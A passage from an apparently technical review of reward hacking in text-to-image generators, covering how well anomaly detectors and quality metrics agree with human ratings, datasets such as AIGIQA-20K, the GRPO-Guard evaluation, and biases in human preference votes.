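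$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\epsilon=\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

The guarantee covers only small changes. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a total distance of 0.1 allows a typical change of about 0.0001 per value, far less than the step between two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The guarantee can stop an attack that depends on invisible changes, but reward training can alter the colours, objects and layout of the whole image, and these changes are too large for it to cover.

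## How far detectors agree with human judgement

A detector is meant to find images that people would reject, so it has to be compared with human ratings. Those ratings depend on the question asked, and a detector can agree well with ratings for one question and poorly with ratings for another.

### Four questions about an image

Raters can judge an image's quality, its authenticity (whether it looks natural), whether it matches its prompt, or which of two images is better. *AIGCIQA2023* (2023) presents a dataset of 2,400 generated images with separate ratings for quality, authenticity and prompt match. These ratings can conflict. For the prompt "a library filled with kids reading books", one image looks more authentic than another but has lower quality and matches the prompt less well. For "a girl", the image that matches the prompt better has lower quality and looks less authentic.

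Reward hacking can widen these gaps. The white duck is a good, natural picture that fails only to match its prompt. Training on the accuracy of text in images (OCR) can have the opposite effect, producing good lettering in a poor picture. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which lettering filled more and more of each image until little else was left, although a rater who judged only the lettering would have approved of the results.

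The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) treats text accuracy and visual quality as separate judgements. This is a sensible design for a generator trained on OCR, but the annotator was one of the paper's own researchers, who had a stake in the result.

Choosing between two images is usually easier than giving a score, but the judgement is only relative, so an image can be preferred even when both are ruined.

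### Off-distribution and disliked are different properties

Suppose a detector checks 100 images and people then say which ones they dislike. The table gives invented counts and an example for each case.

| | People like it | People dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 8 images, such as one in a striking new style | 12 images, such as one with noise all over the sky |
| Detector passes it | 70 images, such as an ordinary lighthouse | 10 images, such as one with a duplicated hand |

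The detector and the people agree on 82 images. This sounds good, but a detector that never flagged anything would agree with them on 78. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The detector flags 20% of the images and people dislike 22%, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.20\times0.22+0.80\times0.78 = 0.668$, and $\kappa$ is 0.46. The detector that never flags anything has a $\kappa$ of 0.

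The two kinds of disagreement have different causes. The image in a new style is off-distribution, so the detector is correct, but people like the result. The duplicated hand is a structural artifact, which pixel statistics miss. Learned quality metrics can miss such artifacts too, as MANIQA did on Hong and colleagues' image pairs.

### How to measure agreement

The usual summary of people's ratings is the mean opinion score, the average rating of an image over all raters. Some raters are stricter than others or use more of the scale, so researchers often convert each person's ratings first. With $r_{ij}$ for rater $i$'s rating of image $j$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of that rater's ratings, the converted rating is

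$$z_{ij}=\frac{r_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Researchers then compare the averages with a detector's scores using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the images. In the following example with five invented images, rank 1 is the image people like best, or the one the detector scores as least anomalous.

| Image | Mean opinion score | Anomaly score | Rank by people | Rank by detector |
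|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse by day | 4.5 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Lighthouse at dusk | 4.1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Lighthouse in a new style | 3.6 | 0.70 | 3 | 5 |
| Blurred lighthouse | 2.8 | 0.45 | 4 | 3 |
| Noisy lighthouse | 1.5 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each image:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1-48/120 = 0.6$. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they have no relation and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

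Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. The five images form 10 pairs, and the detector puts 7 of them in the same order as people do, which gives an accuracy of 70%. Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 0.4. If there are no ties, a published value of $\tau$ can be converted to an accuracy with the formula $(1+\tau)/2$.

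Disagreement among raters limits how high these numbers can go. Suppose ratings differ between images with a standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and each rater adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Even a perfect predictor of average opinion can then have a correlation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2/N}}$$

with the mean of $N$ ratings. If the two standard deviations are equal, the limit is 0.71 with one rater and 0.98 with 21.

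Datasets of choices between two images often have only one vote per pair. If 80% of people prefer the better image in every pair, a perfect predictor would agree with only 80% of the votes, and two randomly chosen people would agree on only 68% of pairs.

### Ratings of generated images

AGIQA-3K (2023) was one of the first large sets of rated images from text-to-image generators. It contains 2,982 images for 300 prompts, with separate scores from 0 to 5 for quality and for how well the image matches the prompt, according to *Bringing Textual Prompt to AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2024).

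A year later, Li, Kou and colleagues (2024) collected 420,000 ratings of images from 15 generators for *AIGIQA-20K*. They varied the guidance strength, the number of sampling steps and the shape of the image to get a realistic range of flaws. Raters gave each image a single score for both its quality and its match to the prompt.

More recent datasets are more specialised or much larger. *AGHI-QA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers only images of people, from 10 generators. In addition to the ratings, three people marked which of the face, body, arms, hands, legs and feet were visible and which were distorted. Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on Arena votes, which come from a public leaderboard, span April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators.

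| Dataset | Size | Raters | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIQA-3K (2023) | 2,982 images | About 42 ratings per image | Quality and match, separately |
| AIGIQA-20K (2024) | 20,000 images | 21 | One overall score |
| AGHI-QA (2025) | 4,000 images | 23 | Quality and match, separately, plus distorted body parts |
| Arena votes (2026) | About 5 million pairs | Public voters | Better of two images |

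AGHI-QA's body-part labels are the most useful addition for detecting structural artifacts because they show which part is malformed. Its quality score combines the naturalness of the body, technical flaws and aesthetic appeal, so a beautiful portrait with a malformed hand can still score well.

The three sets of rated images come from released generators, not from checkpoints deliberately over-optimised for a reward. These images can show how well a metric works on ordinary generated images, including some made with unusual sampler settings.

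### How well the metrics do

Li, Kou and colleagues tested BRISQUE, NIQE and several learned models on their images without further training. The table shows results for images made with each generator's default guidance strength, and for images with guidance between half and twice the default. The last two columns give pairwise accuracy, calculated from the published values of $\tau$ assuming no ties.

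| Metric | Spearman, default | Spearman, altered | Pairs correct, default | Pairs correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIQE | 0.19 | 0.00 | 56% | 50% |
| BRISQUE | 0.28 | 0.19 | 59% | 56% |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.39 | 0.21 | 63% | 57% |
| MUSIQ | 0.51 | 0.37 | 68% | 63% |
| ImageReward | 0.66 | 0.62 | 74% | 72% |
| HPS | 0.67 | 0.64 | 74% | 73% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 0.64 | 75% | 73% |
| Q-Align | 0.77 | 0.69 | 79% | 75% |

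NIQE and BRISQUE are only slightly better than guessing, and with altered guidance, NIQE scores are unrelated to the ratings. With 21 raters, noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain this. Q-Align, a quality metric built on a multimodal language model, does best even though it doesn't use the prompt.

The drop under altered guidance is the result closest to reward hacking, because strong guidance also causes the oversaturation seen in reward hacking. Li, Kou and colleagues attribute the drop to flaws such as extra fingers, which are absent from the natural photographs that most quality metrics were designed for. They grouped weak and strong guidance together, so the drop can't be attributed to oversaturation alone. NIQE's correlation also fell from 0.20 to 0.03 when the generators used fewer sampling steps, while most of the other metrics did better on those images.

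NIQE agrees with human ratings much better on AGIQA-3K than on AIGIQA-20K. *CLIP-AGIQA* (2024) reports linear and rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 for it on AGIQA-3K, and a $\tau$ of 0.39 means that NIQE puts about 69% of image pairs in the same order as people do. One possible reason for the difference is that AGIQA-3K has a separate quality score, whereas AIGIQA-20K's overall score also depends on the prompt, which NIQE ignores. Li, Kou and colleagues also left older types of generator out of AIGIQA-20K, which may have narrowed the range of quality and made the images harder to rank.

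Training on ratings of generated images helps a lot. It raised the agreement between DBCNN, a neural-network quality metric, and human ratings on AIGIQA-20K from 0.47 to 0.85. But the test images came from a random split of the same dataset, with the same 15 generators, so agreement could be much lower on images from a new generator or on reward-hacked images.

### Why the correlation fails at extreme scores

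PickScore and HPS are among the best predictors of human judgement in the table, but both can be hacked. A score's correlation with human judgement on ordinary images is weak evidence of how well it predicts human judgement on the images it scores highest.

A narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Suppose a reward model's scores and people's ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7. Among the 1% of images with the highest scores, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.31 times that of the full set, and the correlation drops to about 0.29. People still rate these images about 1.9 standard deviations above the overall average, but the score is a poor guide to which of them is best.

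The second reason is more serious because it can make the selected images bad. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains an exploit. On average, these images score 5 standard deviations above ordinary images, but people rate them 2 standard deviations below. Because they are so rare, they lower the overall correlation with human ratings only from 0.70 to 0.68, too small a drop to notice in a test. But about 80% of the images that score more than 3.5 standard deviations above the ordinary average contain exploits, and the group's average quality is lower than that of ordinary images.

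Training can be worse than selection because it makes the exploit more common. It can also produce images unlike any in the test set, and the correlation measured on that set is not evidence about them. The same applies to a quality metric used as a detector. Testing whether it works on reward-hacked images requires human ratings of images from several stages of optimisation, including the late ones.

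### The GRPO-Guard evaluation

Wang, Liang and colleagues ran a human evaluation on images of this kind. Their method, GRPO-Guard, modifies Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which are supposed to limit how much a single update can change the probability of an image. They found that for flow models this limit almost never applied to updates towards high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard rescales the limited quantity to restore the limit.

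They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, with and without GRPO-Guard. To check for reward hacking, they divided three held-out rewards, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, by the base model's values and averaged the results, so the base model scores 1.00. They call this average the gold score, although it contains no human ratings.

| Generator | Training reward | Reward, usual method | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, usual method | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
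|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion | OCR | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX | OCR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

In the human evaluation, people compared 100 pairs of images from the usual methods and from GRPO-Guard, on the GenEval and OCR tasks. They judged image quality, match with the prompt and overall quality, and could declare a tie. Wang, Liang and colleagues report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality. The CVPR 2026 supplement to *GRPO-Guard* describes the same design, but it shows win, tie and loss rates only as a chart and does not state how many people took part.

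These human judgements agree with the automatic scores. The training rewards, which measure whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, hardly differ between the methods, while the gold score is higher with GRPO-Guard in every row. With only 100 pairs and no ties, though, a win rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. People compared only the two trained models, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer either to the base model.

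The evaluation left out the PickScore task, where a human check would have been most informative. On that task, Wang, Liang and colleagues saw nearly identical faces from different random seeds and distorted body proportions, and considered the images unusable in practice, even though the gold score had risen by 16% under Flow-GRPO. The held-out rewards had not reflected either problem. People comparing one pair of images at a time might also have missed the identical faces.

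### When people overrule the scores

The 2025 user study by Ba and colleagues is a clearer case of disagreement. People preferred the team's HP-trained model to the base model. The study also included a model tuned on PickScore and one tuned on a combination of ICT and HP. Its ten annotators considered how well an image expressed the prompt and how attractive it was.

| | Tuned on PickScore | Tuned on HP | Tuned on ICT and HP |
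|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.72 | 22.23 | 22.15 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.92 | 6.67 | 6.56 |
| ImageReward | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| CLIP score | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Human win rate against the PickScore model | | 61.7% | 71.4% |

PickScore, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward all rank the three models in the opposite order to the human comparisons. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward were held out from the PickScore training, so checking them would have given false reassurance. CLIP score ranks the models in the same order as the human comparisons. GenEval's colour test, which checks whether objects have the colours in the prompt, also indicated a problem, with the PickScore model scoring 0.74 and the base model 0.80. Ba and colleagues describe the PickScore model's images as distorted in style and colour.

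Even these win rates don't give a simple ranking, because they depend partly on which models are compared. The combined model beat the base model in only 67% of comparisons, less often than the HP model did, but it beat the PickScore model more often than the HP model did. Annotators did not compare the PickScore model with the base model, so it is unclear whether PickScore training made the images worse or just improved them less.

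### Do raters teach the exploit?

Reward models learn from human choices, so the exploits may come from human preferences. If voters tend to pick the more colourful of two images, a reward model will learn to favour colour, and a generator trained on it will produce oversaturated images.

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studies inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. It found that the reward model HPSv2 favours bright light, rich detail and vivid colour, while PickScore favours dim light, simple scenes and muted colour. Both models learned from human choices, so a universal taste for vivid colour can't fully explain HPSv2's bias. The choice of images, the instructions and the voters may matter as much. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) confirms the two tendencies with measurements. It also finds that averaging the preferences of several reward models gives results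 between the two, which works here because the biases are opposite.

Its researchers also think the brightest and most vivid images from HPSv2 training deviate from human taste. A reward model can learn a preference correctly and still extend it too far. Suppose people give images an average rating of 3.0 at a saturation of 0.2, 3.5 at 0.3 and 4.0 at 0.4, but only 2.0 at 0.8. If the training data stop at 0.4, a straight line through them predicts a rating of 6.0 at 0.8, above the top of a five-point scale. Even if every rating is honest, the lack of ratings above 0.4 leaves an error that training can exploit.

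Stronger evidence that raters' tastes distort their judgement of quality comes from a study of faces rather than colour. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the images were AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. They compared only the two photographs, which ruled out differences in how well a generator had worked. People still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when asked to judge fidelity and quality ($p = 0.0018$) and when asked for their aesthetic preference ($p = 0.0006$). The effect was significantly stronger under the aesthetic instruction.

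A bias towards attractive faces can change a leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their wins against each other. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real photographs, the generated faces led by 124 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive, the photographs led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also smaller.

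The wording of the question may also affect the reward model. The people whose rankings trained ImageReward were told to consider fidelity, match with the prompt and harmlessness, while PickScore's voters clicked on the image they personally preferred. ImageReward's scores correlated with attractiveness at only 0.30, less than half of PickScore's correlation. This fits an effect of wording, but the two models also differ in their training images and networks.

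The votes also show biases related to who appears in the image. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examined Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. It compared pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing, and found that people's choices were imbalanced by gender. Choices were also imbalanced between ethnic groups. The chosen images may have been better in other ways, so these counts don't measure prejudice directly, but a reward model could learn the pattern either way.

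Developers can try to remove such biases. Ban and colleagues filtered out careless voters before training their Arena reward model. This should remove random clicks, but not a taste that careful voters share. During training, they also added noise to each image and randomly changed its brightness, contrast and saturation to make the model less sensitive to these properties. A reward model insensitive to saturation would neither favour nor penalise garish images for their saturation, so pixel statistics would still be needed to catch them.

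### Quick choices and careful inspection

People often argue that viewers like these exploits only at first glance. Fine noise can look like detail in a small image, and over-sharpening can make one picture stand out beside another, but the same viewer might reject both on closer inspection. Mannering and colleagues found a hint of this with faces. Participants who took longer over the survey tended to show less attractiveness bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

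TechRadar's *‘The noise patterns are awful’* (September 2026) illustrates how easily people can overlook grain. After complaints on Reddit about OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, Eric Hal Schwartz made four test images, asking for smooth gradients and no noise. A mug with a painted landscape impressed him until he looked more closely and saw grain across the plain grey background. An owl had convincing feathers, but the clear sky behind it was speckled. Schwartz was the only tester and already knew about the complaints. He does not attribute the grain to reward optimisation, and it could have other causes.

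A noise estimate taken only from smooth regions would probably have detected this grain. If voters had preferred the owl in a quick comparison, that detection would have lowered the detector's score in any test based on their votes. Disagreement with human ratings therefore doesn't always mean the detector is wrong.

Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing people the same pairs of reward-tuned and base-model images twice, first for a few seconds at reduced size and later at full size with no time limit. If people changed their minds mostly about images that a detector flags, training on quick votes would be leading reward models to favour flaws that people reject once they see them. If people still preferred the flagged images, the detector would be flagging features that they like. Nobody seems to have published such a test on reward-tuned images.
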